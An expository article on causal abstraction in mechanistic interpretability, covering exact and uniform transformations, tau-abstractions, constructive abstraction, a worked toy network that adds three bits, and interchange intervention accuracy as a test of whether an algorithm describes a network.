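# Exact and approximate causal abstraction: which interventions must commute, how error is measured, and when it supports a constitution claim

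## Causal models at two levels, and what a constitution claim says

Causal abstraction is a relation between two causal models of one system, a detailed (low-level) model and a simpler (high-level) one. The low-level model may track every voter in an election or every unit in an artificial neural network, while the high-level model tracks a few summary quantities. The high-level model is an abstraction of the low-level one if changing something in the low-level model and then translating the outcome into high-level terms gives the same result as translating the change first and making it in the high-level model. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) motivates the idea with a political scientist who can analyse an election voter by voter or through blocs such as midwestern blue-collar workers, and who wants to know whether the second description is faithful to the first.

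Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reconstruct what trained neural networks compute internally, have adopted the idea. Anyone who has a network's weights can trace every multiplication from input to output, so in one sense the explanation is already complete. Researchers at Stanford AI Lab see something of a paradox in this, because such a trace does not answer the questions people have about the network, such as whether it treats all groups fairly. Correct outputs do not reveal the network's algorithm either. A network that adds three numbers without error might add the first two and then the third, or it might do something quite different that gives the same result. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, take the field's motivating question to be when a readable algorithm is a faithful interpretation of a network's opaque details.

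### Structural causal models and interventions

A structural causal model consists of variables and equations. Beckers and Halpern divide the variables into exogenous ones, whose values come from outside the model, and endogenous ones, each of which has an equation that gives its value as a function of the other variables. Every variable has a range, the set of values it can take. A choice of values for all the exogenous variables is a *context*. If the dependencies between variables contain no loops, each context determines a single value for every variable, which can be found by working through the equations in order. Any randomness comes from a probability distribution over contexts.

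An intervention fixes one or more endogenous variables at chosen values by replacing each variable's equation with a constant and leaving all other equations unchanged. Its effects therefore run only downstream. In a model where an advertisement influences a vote, forcing the vote to "yes" does not change whether the advertisement ran, although *observing* a "yes" would be some evidence that it did. Geiger and colleagues call this a hard intervention to distinguish it from a soft one, which replaces the equation with a new equation instead of a constant. "Intervention" alone usually means the hard kind.

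A feed-forward neural network already has this form. Its units are the variables, the input is the context, and the weights together with the activation function supply the equations. For a hidden unit of the common ReLU type the equation is

h = max(0, w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + … + wₖnₖ),

where the n's are the values of the units in the layer before and the w's are the weights. Networks are also much easier to experiment on than brains or economies. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, point out that the standard obstacle to causal inference, variables that nobody can observe, simply does not arise, since a researcher can read and overwrite every unit.

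*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) gives a small example in which a network receives the input [0, 1], representing the pair False, True. Its two hidden units take the values −0.34 and 0.94, and its output is −1.2, which counts as False because it is below zero. If the first hidden unit is fixed at 1.34 and the rest of the network computes as before, the output becomes 0.48, which counts as True. The paper also intervenes on a Boolean algorithm for the same task. When the input is False, True, setting an intermediate variable to True changes the algorithm's output to True. In this example, the two models respond alike to interventions that seem to correspond. The theory of abstraction defines precisely what it means for interventions to correspond.

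### The state map, the intervention map and the two routes

Two translations are necessary. One is the *state map*, written τ, which takes each complete state of the low-level model to a complete state of the high-level model. Beckers and Halpern illustrate it with 99 voters and two advertisements that a campaign can run. The voters form three groups of 33, and members of each group respond to the advertisements in the same way. The low-level model has a variable for every vote and one for the total. The high-level model keeps only the number of yes votes in each group and a binary variable for who won. The state map adds up the votes in each group and checks whether the overall total is a majority.

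A state map usually discards information, and it can discard too much. Beckers and Halpern warn against merging three variables into their sum when settings with the same sum lead to different outcomes. No high-level equation could then get the effects right, because one high-level state would represent several low-level states that behave differently.

The *intervention map*, written ω, takes low-level interventions to high-level ones. In the voting example, ω maps running an advertisement in the low-level model to running the same advertisement in the high-level model. Interventions on individual voters are harder to map. Forcing voter 3 to vote yes leaves the group's total anywhere between 1 and 33, so it does not correspond to setting the total to any particular number, and Beckers and Halpern see no clear candidate for what ω should map it to. Their example works only because it excludes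 such interventions, so they make a set of *allowed interventions* part of the causal model itself. These are the interventions somebody cares about, perhaps because they involve variables that person controls.

With both maps in hand, one can draw a square. At one corner stands a low-level intervention, and at the opposite corner a high-level state. Two routes connect them. On the first route, carry out the intervention in the low-level model, let the equations run, and translate the resulting state with τ. On the second, translate the intervention with ω and carry out its translation in the high-level model. The square *commutes* if both routes end in the same state. For two models that take the same inputs the condition is

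τ( L(u, i) ) = H( u, ω(i) ),

where L(u, i) is the complete state of the low-level model in context u after intervention i, and H does the same job for the high-level model. Doing nothing also counts as an intervention, the empty one, and for that case the equation amounts to agreement in normal running. Every other case is a counterfactual. Rubenstein and colleagues (2017) stated the requirement for probability distributions in place of single states and called the resulting relation an exact transformation.

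### Constitution claims

Interpretability researchers often want to claim that certain parts of a network *are* the computation, not just that an algorithm describes the network well. Philosophers of science have a vocabulary for this kind of claim, developed mostly for biology. Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, follow Wesley Salmon in distinguishing two kinds of explanation. An etiological explanation cites the earlier causes of an event, while a constitutive explanation describes the event's components and their organisation.

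Their running example is the roundworm *C. elegans*, which backs up when something touches its head. The etiological explanation covers how the worm evolved and developed. The constitutive explanation starts with two sensory neurons, ALML and ALMR, which turn the touch into an electrical signal. The signal passes through intervening networks to motor neurons and muscles, and the worm reverses. A *constitution claim* is the claim that a phenomenon consists in certain parts working together, and that those parts do not merely cause it or correlate with it. Causes must be distinct from their effects, so the firing of ALML, which is a stage of the worm's response to touch, cannot be a cause of that whole response.

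*Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) lists several studies that found circuits in language models. A circuit is a subset of a network's components together with the connections between them. According to the researchers, one of these circuits implements indirect object identification, the task of continuing "After Anna and Tom sat down, Tom passed the salt to" with "Anna". If "implements" is taken in its strongest sense, this is a constitution claim, meaning that the joint activity of those components is the model's selection of "Anna".

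Correlation would be much easier to show. A researcher can train a probe, a small classifier that tries to recover some quantity from a network's internal values. But a probe can succeed even when the network does not rely on that quantity. Geiger and colleagues show this with a network they designed so that certain information has no effect on the output, though a probe can still recover it.

Constitution claims about networks also tend to be more specific than those about worms. They specify an algorithm and an *alignment*, a proposed assignment of parts of the network to the algorithm's variables. The parts need not be single neurons. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) notes that neurons, parameters and attention heads often fail to match functional roles, so finding the right parts is a large share of the problem. By Craver's standard, quoted in Baumgartner and Casini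 (2025), a good constitutive explanation covers "all and only" the relevant components, activities and organisational features, so an account that leaves out a working part fails even if everything it includes is correct.

### Mutual manipulability

How does anyone find out whether a part belongs to a mechanism? Carl Craver proposed a test in 2007 that he took from the practice of neuroscientists. By this *mutual manipulability* test, a component's activity is constitutively relevant to a phenomenon if

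- the component is part of the system that shows the phenomenon,
- some change to the component's activity changes the phenomenon, and
- some change to the phenomenon changes the component's activity.

For the worm, the second condition requires bottom-up experiments. The experimenter silences ALML and checks whether the worm still reverses, or stimulates the neuron with a current and checks whether the worm reverses without being touched. The third condition requires a top-down experiment, in which the experimenter taps the worm's head and records from ALML. Craver offered the conditions as sufficient, not necessary, so they don't settle whether a part that passes in only one direction helps constitute the behavior. Philosophers still dispute whether it is coherent to speak of intervening on a whole with respect to its parts, and Craver and colleagues have since revised the test in response.

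Mutual manipulability is easy to satisfy because it requires only that some change to the component alter the phenomenon and some change to the phenomenon alter the component. Each change can be of any size or kind. In the more formal wording, the phenomenon takes the value f(x) when an experimenter sets the component to x, but f can be any function for which the intervention makes a difference, and nobody has to specify it beforehand. This is reasonable for a neuron whose role is still unknown, since the point is to find out whether the neuron is involved at all. An algorithm, by contrast, fixes f completely. If a unit holds the running total in an addition, then setting it to 2 must produce the output that a running total of 2 would produce. Some other change in the output would be evidence against the claim that the unit holds the running total, but it would still count as support under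 mutual manipulability.

### A toy pair

A small example, adapted from one that Geiger and colleagues used in 2021, shows the gap. In their example, a network adds three digits, and the hypothesis is that it adds the first two before adding the third. In this version, the inputs a, b and c are each 0 or 1, and both models receive the same inputs.

| | Algorithm (high-level model) | Network (low-level model) |
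|---|---|---|
| Intermediate step | S = a + b | h1 = a + b and h2 = a + b |
| Output | O = S + c | o = h1 + c if h1 = h2; o = h1 + 1 − c if h1 ≠ h2 |

The state map takes the value of S from h1 and the value of O from o, and it ignores h2. The natural counterpart of the intervention "set h1 to 2" is therefore "set S to 2". A network could compare h1 with h2 using a few more ReLU units, but the toy model includes the comparison in the output equation to keep the example small.

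On each of the eight possible inputs, h1 equals h2, so the second clause of the output equation never applies and the network returns a + b + c, as the algorithm does. No test on inputs and outputs could distinguish them. On the input a = 1, b = 0, c = 0, both hidden units are 1 and the correct sum is 1. We can then fix one variable at a time.

| Value set | Algorithm's output, S set | Network's output, h1 set | Network's output, h2 set |
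|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Setting S to 2 gives 2 in the algorithm, but setting h1 to 2 gives 3 in the network. Setting S to 0 lowers the algorithm's output to 0, but setting h1 to 0 leaves the network's output unchanged. Setting h2 to any value other than 1 gives an output of 2, because the network uses h2 as a check on h1 rather than as a quantity to add to c.

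Both hidden units nevertheless pass the mutual manipulability test. From the bottom up, setting either one to 2 changes the output. From the top down, changing the network's input from 1 + 0 + 0 to 1 + 1 + 0 moves both units from 1 to 2. A researcher with only this test could report both units as components of an adding mechanism but couldn't tell which of them, if either, corresponds to S. The algorithm has no variable for h2, even though h2 affects the network's output.

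The toy example is artificial, but similar mismatches appear in the literature. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small Boolean network that is correct on all four of its inputs. The paper compares the network with an algorithm under 32 matched interventions, 16 for each of two intermediate variables, and the outputs differ in six of them.

Whether the algorithm describes the toy network depends on which interventions are allowed. If the only allowed intervention is the empty one, the two agree everywhere. If a researcher may set h1 alone, they no longer agree everywhere. If she must always set h1 and h2 together, to the same value, they agree again, because the network then outputs that value plus c. The general theory does not specify which interventions to evaluate, as *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*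 (2025) states.

The size of a disagreement matters too. When h1 and h2 differ, the toy network's output is off by one, which might be negligible in a long sum but is a serious error in a sum of three bits. Researchers rarely find a perfect match. Geiger and colleagues concluded in 2021 that a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another "partially realizes" the structure of a logical algorithm. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* takes the view that a higher rate of agreement gives more justification for reasoning about the algorithm in place of the network. Before anyone can say that these parts of the network constitute that computation, we need to know which interventions the network and the algorithm must agree on, and how closely.

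## Exact transformations and the stricter definitions that followed

The first general definition leaves the choice of interventions to whoever builds the models. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, make the allowed interventions part of each model, alongside its equations and the probability distribution over its exogenous variables. In their example, a room has a window and two light bulbs. People can remove the bulbs, but they can't reach the switch and there are no curtains, so the model allows only interventions that turn off one or both bulbs. Adding an intervention that turns the second bulb on would give a different model with the same equations.

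### The conditions for an exact transformation

Interventions have a natural order. One intervention comes before another if the second sets all the same variables to the same values and possibly sets others too. Removing the first bulb comes before removing both, because removing both only adds the removal of the second bulb. Removing only the first bulb does not come before or after removing only the second.

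Write P_L(i) for the distribution over low-level states after intervention i, and P_H(j) for the distribution over high-level states after intervention j. The high-level model is an *exact transformation* of the low-level one under the state map τ if there is an intervention map ω, from the allowed low-level interventions to the allowed high-level ones, such that

- ω is surjective, so every allowed high-level intervention translates at least one allowed low-level intervention,
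- ω preserves the order of interventions, and
- τ( P_L(i) ) = P_H( ω(i) ) for every allowed low-level intervention i.

The last condition is the commuting square with distributions in place of single states. Surjectivity requires that every high-level intervention can be carried out through some low-level one. If the high-level model of a gas contains the intervention "set the temperature to 300 kelvin", some change to the motions of the molecules must produce that temperature. Many different changes usually would, so ω is usually many-to-one.

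Rubenstein and colleagues give two examples of what can go wrong when ω doesn't preserve the order of interventions. In one, X₁ is random, X₂ always equals −X₁, and X₃ is their sum plus noise. The high-level model replaces X₁ and X₂ with a single variable Y₁ for the sum, but gives Y₁ the distribution that X₁ has. Without any intervention in the low-level model, the sum is always 0, which matches the high-level model when Y₁ is set to 0. Setting X₂ to 0 makes the sum equal X₁, which matches the high-level model with no intervention. An ω that pairs the interventions this way satisfies the equality of distributions in every case, yet it maps the empty intervention to a non-empty one. Preserving order rules this out, because the empty intervention comes before all others.

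Requiring only that ω send the empty intervention to the empty intervention would not be enough. Suppose X₁ is always 1 unless an intervention changes it. Setting X₂ to 0 makes the sum 1, and setting X₁ to 0 as well makes it 0. The second low-level intervention includes the first, but their translations, "set Y₁ to 1" and "set Y₁ to 0", contradict each other.

Under all these conditions, Rubenstein and colleagues prove a theorem they call causal consistency. Suppose an undisturbed system undergoes an intervention i, and then whatever more is needed to reach a later intervention j. Translating to the high-level model before i, after i or after j, and continuing there, gives the same distribution. A person can therefore reason about a sequence of interventions using the high-level model alone. The theorem is also their reason for treating the high-level variables as causes in their own right,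 rather than as mere functions of the real causes.

Exact transformations are also transitive. If a program is an exact transformation of the assembly code, and the assembly code is an exact transformation of the hardware, then the program is an exact transformation of the hardware. One can therefore check a long chain of descriptions by checking each adjacent pair.

### Why total cholesterol fails as a cause of heart disease

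Total blood cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, LDL, which harms the heart, and HDL, which protects it. For a long time doctors considered the total an important variable in heart disease. When researchers assigned patients to diets that raised or lowered it, some experiments found that higher total cholesterol increased heart disease, and others found that it reduced heart disease. Rubenstein and colleagues attribute this conflict to the use of total cholesterol as the variable.

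Suppose a patient has an LDL level of 100 and an HDL level of 50. One diet sets the levels to 120 and 50, another to 100 and 70. Both translate into "set total cholesterol to 170". The high-level model has one distribution of heart disease for that intervention, while the low-level model has two different ones. The equality can therefore hold for at most one of the diets. Changing the high-level equation would not help, because the state map does not distinguish LDL from HDL. Total cholesterol would work as a high-level variable in a population where everyone had the same HDL level and no diet could alter it.

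Adding or averaging variables is safe when they are interchangeable in their effects. Rubenstein and colleagues prove this for a linear model in which variables W₁, …, Wₙ affect variables Z₁, …, Zₘ through a matrix A of coefficients:

Zᵢ = Aᵢ₁W₁ + … + AᵢₙWₙ + noise.

The high-level model keeps only the average of the W's and the average of the Z's. It is an exact transformation if every column of A has the same sum a, meaning that each W has the same total effect on the Z's. The average of the Z's then equals an/m times the average of the W's, plus averaged noise. (Beckers and Halpern restore the n, which the original paper omits.) The cholesterol example violates the condition because its two columns have opposite signs.

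Equal columns alone are not sufficient, because the theorem also allows only interventions that set all the W's at once, all the Z's at once, or both. Setting W₁ alone would leave the average free to vary with the other W's, and no high-level intervention has that effect. Rubenstein and colleagues say that the transformations in all their examples would no longer be exact if a larger set of interventions were allowed.

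### When the distribution hides a difference

Beckers and Halpern think this definition is too permissive, and they show this with two unrelated models. Suppose one model describes a thermostat and the other an election. Each allows only the empty intervention and has all its probability on a single context, so it is always in one particular state. If τ maps every state of the thermostat model to the one state the election model is ever in, both routes around the square end in that state, so the election model is an exact transformation of the thermostat model. By the same construction, the thermostat model is an exact transformation of the election model.

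The toy network that adds three bits is a less contrived example. Its output is h1 + c when the hidden units h1 and h2 match and h1 + 1 − c when they do not, while the algorithm returns S + c. Here the inputs are exogenous, c is a fair coin flip independent of a and b, h1 gives the value of S, and the network's output gives the value of O. Setting h1 to 2 in the network makes the output 2 or 3 with equal probability, and so does setting S to 2 in the algorithm. Whether h2 matches h1 affects which value of c produces which output, but not the odds. Setting h2 alone leaves the joint distribution of S and O unchanged, so it can translate into the empty intervention.

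The algorithm is therefore an exact transformation of the network over every intervention on the hidden units. But on the input a = 1, b = 0, c = 0, setting h1 to 2 makes the network return 3 where the algorithm returns 2. The errors cancel across the two values of c only when c is a fair coin. If c is 1 nine times out of ten, and a and b are still fair coins, setting h1 to 2 makes the network return 3 in 30% of cases and the algorithm return 3 in 90%. Including c among the variables the state map carries over would also expose the difference.

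Beckers and Halpern close this gap by quantifying over distributions. The high-level model is a *uniform transformation* of the low-level one, for a given τ and ω, if for every distribution over low-level contexts there is a distribution over high-level contexts that makes the transformation exact. They prove that this amounts to having a map τ_U from low-level contexts to high-level contexts such that

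τ( L(u, i) ) = H( τ_U(u), ω(i) )

for every context u and every allowed intervention i. The square now has to commute case by case, and probabilities drop out of the matter. The thermostat and the election fail, as does the toy pair when the units may take any values.

### Letting the state map fix the intervention map

Two more counterexamples remain after this repair. The first depends on the freedom to choose ω. It uses two models, each with binary variables X₁ and X₂. In the first model, X₁ causes X₂ through the equation X₂ = X₁, and only interventions on X₁ are allowed. In the second, the variables are independent, and only interventions that set both to the same value are allowed. Setting X₁ to 1 in the first model gives the state (1, 1), as does setting both variables to 1 in the second. If τ leaves every state unchanged and ω pairs the interventions that give the same state, each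 model is a uniform transformation of the other. Yet the variables match in the first model because X₁ causes X₂, and in the second only because the experimenter sets both. Beckers and Halpern remark that if τ leaves every state as it is, one would expect ω to leave every intervention as it is.

In the second counterexample, the "high-level" model is the more detailed one. It adds to an arbitrary low-level model a switch, X*, that influences every other variable. The equations are those of the original model when X* is 1 and can be anything when X* is 0. The map τ sends each original state to the same state with X* = 1. The enlarged model is then a uniform transformation of the original, although half of its states, those with X* = 0, have no counterpart there. Requiring τ to be surjective, so that every high-level state corresponds to some low-level state, excludes this case.

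To deal with the free choice of ω, Beckers and Halpern derive the intervention map from the state map. Consider a low-level intervention that sets variables X to values x. Collect all the complete low-level states in which X has those values, whatever the other variables are doing, and translate each one with τ. If the result is exactly the set of high-level states in which certain variables Y have values y, then the intervention translates into "set Y to y". In symbols, with [x] for the first set of states and [y] for the second,

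ω_τ( X ← x ) = ( Y ← y ) exactly when τ( [x] ) = [y].

There can be at most one such Y and y. If there is none, the intervention has no translation. These sets include states that the model's equations would never produce, because the rule concerns only what the intervention fixes.

The high-level model is a *τ-abstraction* of the low-level one if

- τ is surjective,
- there is a surjective map between contexts that makes the square commute for every allowed intervention, with ω_τ as the intervention map, and
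- the allowed high-level interventions are exactly the translations of the allowed low-level ones.

Every τ-abstraction is a uniform transformation, but both of the last two counterexamples fail to be τ-abstractions.

In the election with 99 voters, setting the votes of all 33 members of the first group, 20 of them to yes, leaves exactly the high-level states in which that group's total is 20. The rule therefore translates this intervention into setting the total to 20. Forcing only voter 3 to vote yes has no translation, because no high-level intervention restricts a total to the range 1 to 33.

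Whether the election model qualifies as a τ-abstraction therefore depends on what the campaign is allowed to do. If it may only run advertisements, the model with three group totals qualifies. Beckers and Halpern say that one can easily add interventions at both levels and satisfy even their strictest definition. But if someone may bribe voter 3, the same equations with the same state map no longer qualify. Choosing ω freely would not help, because a hard intervention holds at least one variable constant, and bribing one voter holds no group total constant so long as the other votes are uncertain.

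### Energy, and an intervention that translates into nothing

An untranslatable intervention at least announces itself. Trouble of a different kind arises when an intervention has a translation, and the translation is to do nothing. Beckers and Halpern give the example of an object near the earth's surface. The low-level model has its velocity v, height h and mass m, none of which affects the others. The high-level model has its kinetic energy K and potential energy P, and the state map uses the textbook formulas:

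K = ½mv² and P = 9.81mh.

With m fixed at 2, suitable choices of v and h can still produce any values of K and P. The intervention therefore does not restrict the high-level variables, and the rule translates it into the empty intervention. Now suppose that velocity, height and mass are all 1, so that K is 0.5 and P is 9.81. Setting the mass to 2 doubles them to 1 and 19.62, but the empty intervention leaves them unchanged, so the square does not commute.

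Beckers and Halpern keep energy as a high-level variable and restrict the interventions instead. They allow only the empty intervention and those that set velocity, height and mass together, and with this set the energy model is a τ-abstraction. Barring interventions on mass alone would not be enough. Setting just velocity to 1 and mass to 2 would translate into setting K to 1, but the new mass would also double P, which the high-level intervention leaves unchanged.

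The two verdicts concern the same object and formulas but different interventions. The energy model predicts correctly what happens when someone specifies the whole physical state, but it gives misleading predictions when someone swaps the object for a heavier one. Which interventions are relevant depends on how the model is used, and they must be specified before the definition of a τ-abstraction can be applied.

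### Strong and constructive abstraction

Beckers and Halpern's definition of a *strong τ-abstraction* removes that freedom to choose the allowed interventions. A high-level model is a strong τ-abstraction if it is a τ-abstraction when the allowed low-level interventions are all those that have a translation, and if those translations cover every possible high-level intervention. The equations and τ then determine whether the models stand in this relation.

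The energy model fails because of mass, and a small Boolean example fails in the same way. Its low level has three independent bits, X₁, X₂ and X₃, and its high level has two variables, "X₁ or X₃" and "X₂ or X₃". Setting X₃ to 0 translates into the empty intervention because both high-level variables can still take either value. But if X₃ would otherwise have been 1, setting it to 0 changes at least one high-level variable unless X₁ and X₂ are both 1. In this example, allowing only interventions that set X₃ to 0 restores the τ-abstraction, but this excludes even the empty intervention.

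Other models fall short because their high-level variables are not independent of each other. Suppose we describe a grid of 100 by 100 black or white pixels by the number of black pixels in the upper half and the number in the left half. The halves share a quarter of the grid, so the two counts can never differ by more than 2,500. Fixing the first count therefore restricts the second, and no intervention on the pixels can set the first while leaving the second free. Beckers and Halpern accept the pair of counts as a τ-abstraction if interventions always set both, but not as a strong τ-abstraction. A single variable that counts the black pixels in the two halves taken together would qualify as a strong one.

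Their strictest notion, *constructive abstraction*, also requires that the low-level variables can be sorted into separate groups, one for each high-level variable and perhaps one left over, so that τ computes each high-level variable from its own group and ignores the leftovers. The voters can be grouped this way, but the bits in the Boolean example cannot, because X₃ contributes to both high-level variables. Beckers and Halpern expected constructive abstractions to be the most common kind in practice. They also conjectured, without a proof, that strong abstractions are always constructive, perhaps under some minor technical conditions.

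Englberger and Dhami (2025), in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, offer neural-network counterexamples to the conjecture. In one, two concepts lie along perpendicular directions in a plane of activations but do not line up with the two neurons that span it. In the other, three concepts share the plane. In both cases, the concepts cannot be assigned separate neurons. However, neither example appears to be a strong abstraction under the original definition. When two concepts are tilted relative to the neurons, setting one neuron changes what is possible for both concepts, and setting both neurons fixes both concepts. No hard intervention on neurons sets one concept and leaves the other free, so the translations do not cover every high-level intervention. With three concepts in a plane, the linear map from neurons to concepts cannot be surjective. The examples do show that constructive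 abstraction is a poor fit for networks if the low-level variables must be neurons. One remedy is to describe the network in new coordinates and then look for groups of variables, a two-step relation that *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) calls abstraction-under-translation.

Geiger and colleagues break constructive abstraction down into three operations. *Marginalisation* drops the leftover variables and connects their causes directly to their effects. A *variable merge* turns each group into one variable whose values are combinations of the old values. A *value merge* then treats some of those combinations as the same. Their illustration is a small network that computes the larger of two positive numbers x₁ and x₂, using three ReLU units:

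y₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), y₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), y₃ = x₁ + x₂, output = ½(y₁ + y₂ + y₃).

Geiger and colleagues drop y₃, merge y₁ with y₂, and reduce the merged variable to one bit that records whether x₁ is at least as large as x₂. The algorithm returns x₁ if the bit is 1 and x₂ otherwise. They present it as a constructive abstraction of the network, but the two can disagree under intervention. For example, the inputs 6 and 1 give y₁ = 5 and y₂ = 0, and hence a bit of 1. If y₁ and y₂ are set to those values while the network processes the inputs 1 and 1, the network outputs ½(5 + 0 + 2) = 3.5, but the algorithm with its bit set to 1 returns 1. They disagree because reducing the merged variable to one bit discards the size of the difference between the inputs, which affects the output. Merging y₁ and y₂ into their sum would have been safe, since the output depends on them only through the sum.

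Later papers still use these terms, but not always with the same requirements. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) restates Beckers and Halpern's definitions and builds its own on them, and *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (2026) combines the older relation with the condition on groups and calls the result a "constructive exact transformation". In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, by contrast, constructive abstraction concerns interventions limited by what actually happens in the model on its inputs, a much smaller set than all translatable interventions. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, find no consensus about which notion suits which situation. They add a still stronger one, in which each high-level mechanism, and not just the response to each intervention, has to correspond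 to an arrangement of low-level mechanisms.

### The toy pair under each definition

The algorithm is a τ-abstraction of the toy network if every allowed intervention on the hidden units sets both to the same value. Setting both units to s translates into setting S to s, and both models then return s + c.

If other settings are allowed, the algorithm no longer qualifies, because setting h1 alone can make the outputs differ. The unit h2 behaves like mass in the energy example. The state map ignores it, so setting h2 translates to no intervention, but the output still changes.

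No state map fixes this problem as long as O remains the network's output, even if S depends on both units in a more complicated way. Suppose that h1 is p and h2 has a different value, and let s be the value of S that the map assigns to this combination.

| | Network's output | Algorithm's output |
|---|---|---|
| c = 0 | p + 1 | s |
| c = 1 | p | s + 1 |

The first row requires s = p + 1 and the second requires s = p − 1. Raising c lowers the network's output when the units disagree, but it always raises the algorithm's output if S is held fixed. The mismatch is therefore between the network and the algorithm itself, so a better alignment cannot remove it.

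Leaving S undefined whenever h1 and h2 differ would avoid the problem only by excluding every mismatched setting from the comparison. This is the same restriction to equal values, imposed through the state map instead of the list of allowed interventions. Geiger and colleagues permit state maps that cover only some states, though Beckers and Halpern do not.

| Relation | Settings of h1 and h2 considered | Does the algorithm qualify? |
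|---|---|---|
| Exact transformation, c a fair coin | all | yes |
| Exact transformation, c a biased coin | all | no |
| Uniform transformation | all | no |
| τ-abstraction | equal values only | yes |
| τ-abstraction | all | no |
| Strong or constructive abstraction | every translatable one | no |

These are all yes-or-no verdicts; graded versions, such as the one in *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019), measure how badly the square fails to commute.

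Rubenstein and colleagues prove that, in a model without loops, one can drop any variable on which nobody intervenes by substituting its equation wherever it appears. Since h2 is a + b, dropping it changes the output equation to "S + c if S = a + b, and S + 1 − c otherwise". The output now depends directly on a and b, which it does not do in the proposed algorithm.

The network does have a simpler constructive abstraction. It combines h1 and h2 into one variable that records only the value of h1 and whether h2 matches it, which reduces their nine joint values to six. The output is h1 + c if they match and h1 + 1 − c if they do not, and this model agrees with the network however h1 and h2 are set. The six values cannot be merged further, because each gives a different pair of outputs for c = 0 and c = 1.

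Only interventions that make h1 and h2 differ can distinguish the candidate description with a check from the one without. An interchange intervention that copies both units' values from another input never makes them differ, because h1 equals h2 on every input the network can receive.

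## Interchange interventions and how they differ from the full set

In an interchange intervention, a researcher runs a network on one input, records a hidden unit's value, and copies that value into the same unit while the network runs on another input. The value comes from an actual run rather than being a number she picks, such as 2. Geiger and colleagues propose treating "interchange intervention" as a synonym for *activation patching*, another common name in interpretability papers.

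### One swap, step by step

The test needs an alignment and two inputs, a *base* and a *source*. In the toy pair, suppose h1 and h2 together represent S. The base is a = 1, b = 0, c = 0, and the source is a = 1, b = 1, c = 0.

1. Run the network on the source and record the aligned part. Both hidden units are 2.
2. Run the network on the base, but overwrite the aligned part with the recorded values. Both units would have been 1 and are now 2.
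3. Let the rest of the network compute as usual. The units match and c is 0, so the output is 2.
4. Make the matching change in the algorithm. S is 2 on the source, so set S to 2 in the run on the base, which gives 2 + 0 = 2.
5. Compare the two outputs. Here they agree.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of tested swaps that end in agreement:

IIA = (number of tested pairs for which N( b; part ← part(s) ) = A( b; V ← V(s) )) ÷ (number of tested pairs).

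N is the network's output on base b when the part takes the value it has on source s, and A is the algorithm's output after the same change to the matching variable V. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* proposed the measure, called interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). If the base and the source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy on the task. Stanford AI Lab researchers point out that when the two inputs differ, a network that makes no mistakes on the task can still have an imperfect IIA.

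Often no group of whole units corresponds to a variable, so researchers use a *distributed interchange intervention*, which swaps the components of the activations along chosen directions. Let h_b and h_s be a layer's activation vectors on the base and the source, and let R be a matrix whose columns are perpendicular directions of length one. The swap replaces h_b with h_b + R(Rᵀh_s − Rᵀh_b), which takes the components along R from the source and keeps the rest of the base vector. For example, if a layer of two units has the values (1, 0) on the base and (0, 2) on the source, the component along the direction (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6 on the base and 1.6 on the source. The swap therefore moves the base vector one unit along that direction, to (1.6, 0.8). *Distributed alignment search*, or DAS, finds the directions by freezing the network's weights and training R to bring the outputs after a swap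 as close as possible to the algorithm's. This search can itself raise the score. Geiger and colleagues describe the operation as a rotation into new coordinates, an ordinary interchange there, and a rotation back, so what holds for swaps of units also holds for swaps of directions once the network is described in the new coordinates.

### Where the test is narrower than the theory

The exact definitions cover every allowed intervention and compare complete states. An IIA score usually covers much less.

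Swaps can set a part only to its natural states, meaning the settings that some input produces. A layer of real-valued units has infinitely many settings, but a test with a thousand inputs copies at most a thousand of them. Lorenz and Tull call the corresponding relation *interchange abstraction* and show that it is constructive abstraction restricted to natural states. This restriction applies only to the swapped part. Everything else still comes from the base, so the combination can be one that no input produces. In the example with two units, (1.6, 0.8) may be such a combination even though 1.6 is a natural value along the chosen direction. Geiger and colleagues also define *recursive* interchange interventions, which reach further settings by copying a value from a run that already includes a swap. Whether natural states are enough depends on what the claim about the network is meant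 to cover.

The usual comparison also covers only outputs. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out that IIA uses only the high-level model's output under the intervention and ignores its variables, mechanisms and causal graph, which can hide a mismatch. Suppose an algorithm computes S = a + b, doubles it to get D, and adds c. A network computes p = a + b and q = 2(a + b) in separate units, both from the inputs, but its output is 2p + c and nothing uses q. If p stands for S and q for D, swapping p always gives the right output. But whenever the swap changes S, D changes in the algorithm while q keeps its old value, so the translated state is wrong. A score for S alone misses this problem, which swapping q would reveal.

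Comparing only outputs has a practical advantage. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) notes that IIA can evaluate consistency under intervention without a fully specified map over the variables. A researcher has to specify which part to overwrite, but not which value of S each activation pattern represents.

A researcher also cannot run every swap on a large model. The toy pair has 64 combinations of base and source, but a language model's possible inputs cannot all be listed. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes a typical workflow as sampling a few thousand pairs of inputs and a few thousand interventions, then reporting a single number. That number estimates an average over some population of inputs and swaps, so it has sampling error, and it is hard to interpret unless the researcher specifies the population.

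The test for agreement can be more or less strict. For language models, *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) counts a swap as a success if the token (a word or piece of a word) with the highest score afterwards is the algorithm's answer. A swap that raises the right answer's probability from 1% to 45% therefore fails if another answer has more than 45%. This criterion can be consistent with the exact theory. In an example from Geiger and colleagues, the state map itself translates two output units into "True" if the first is larger than the second. The resulting claim covers which answer the network gives, but not its confidence.

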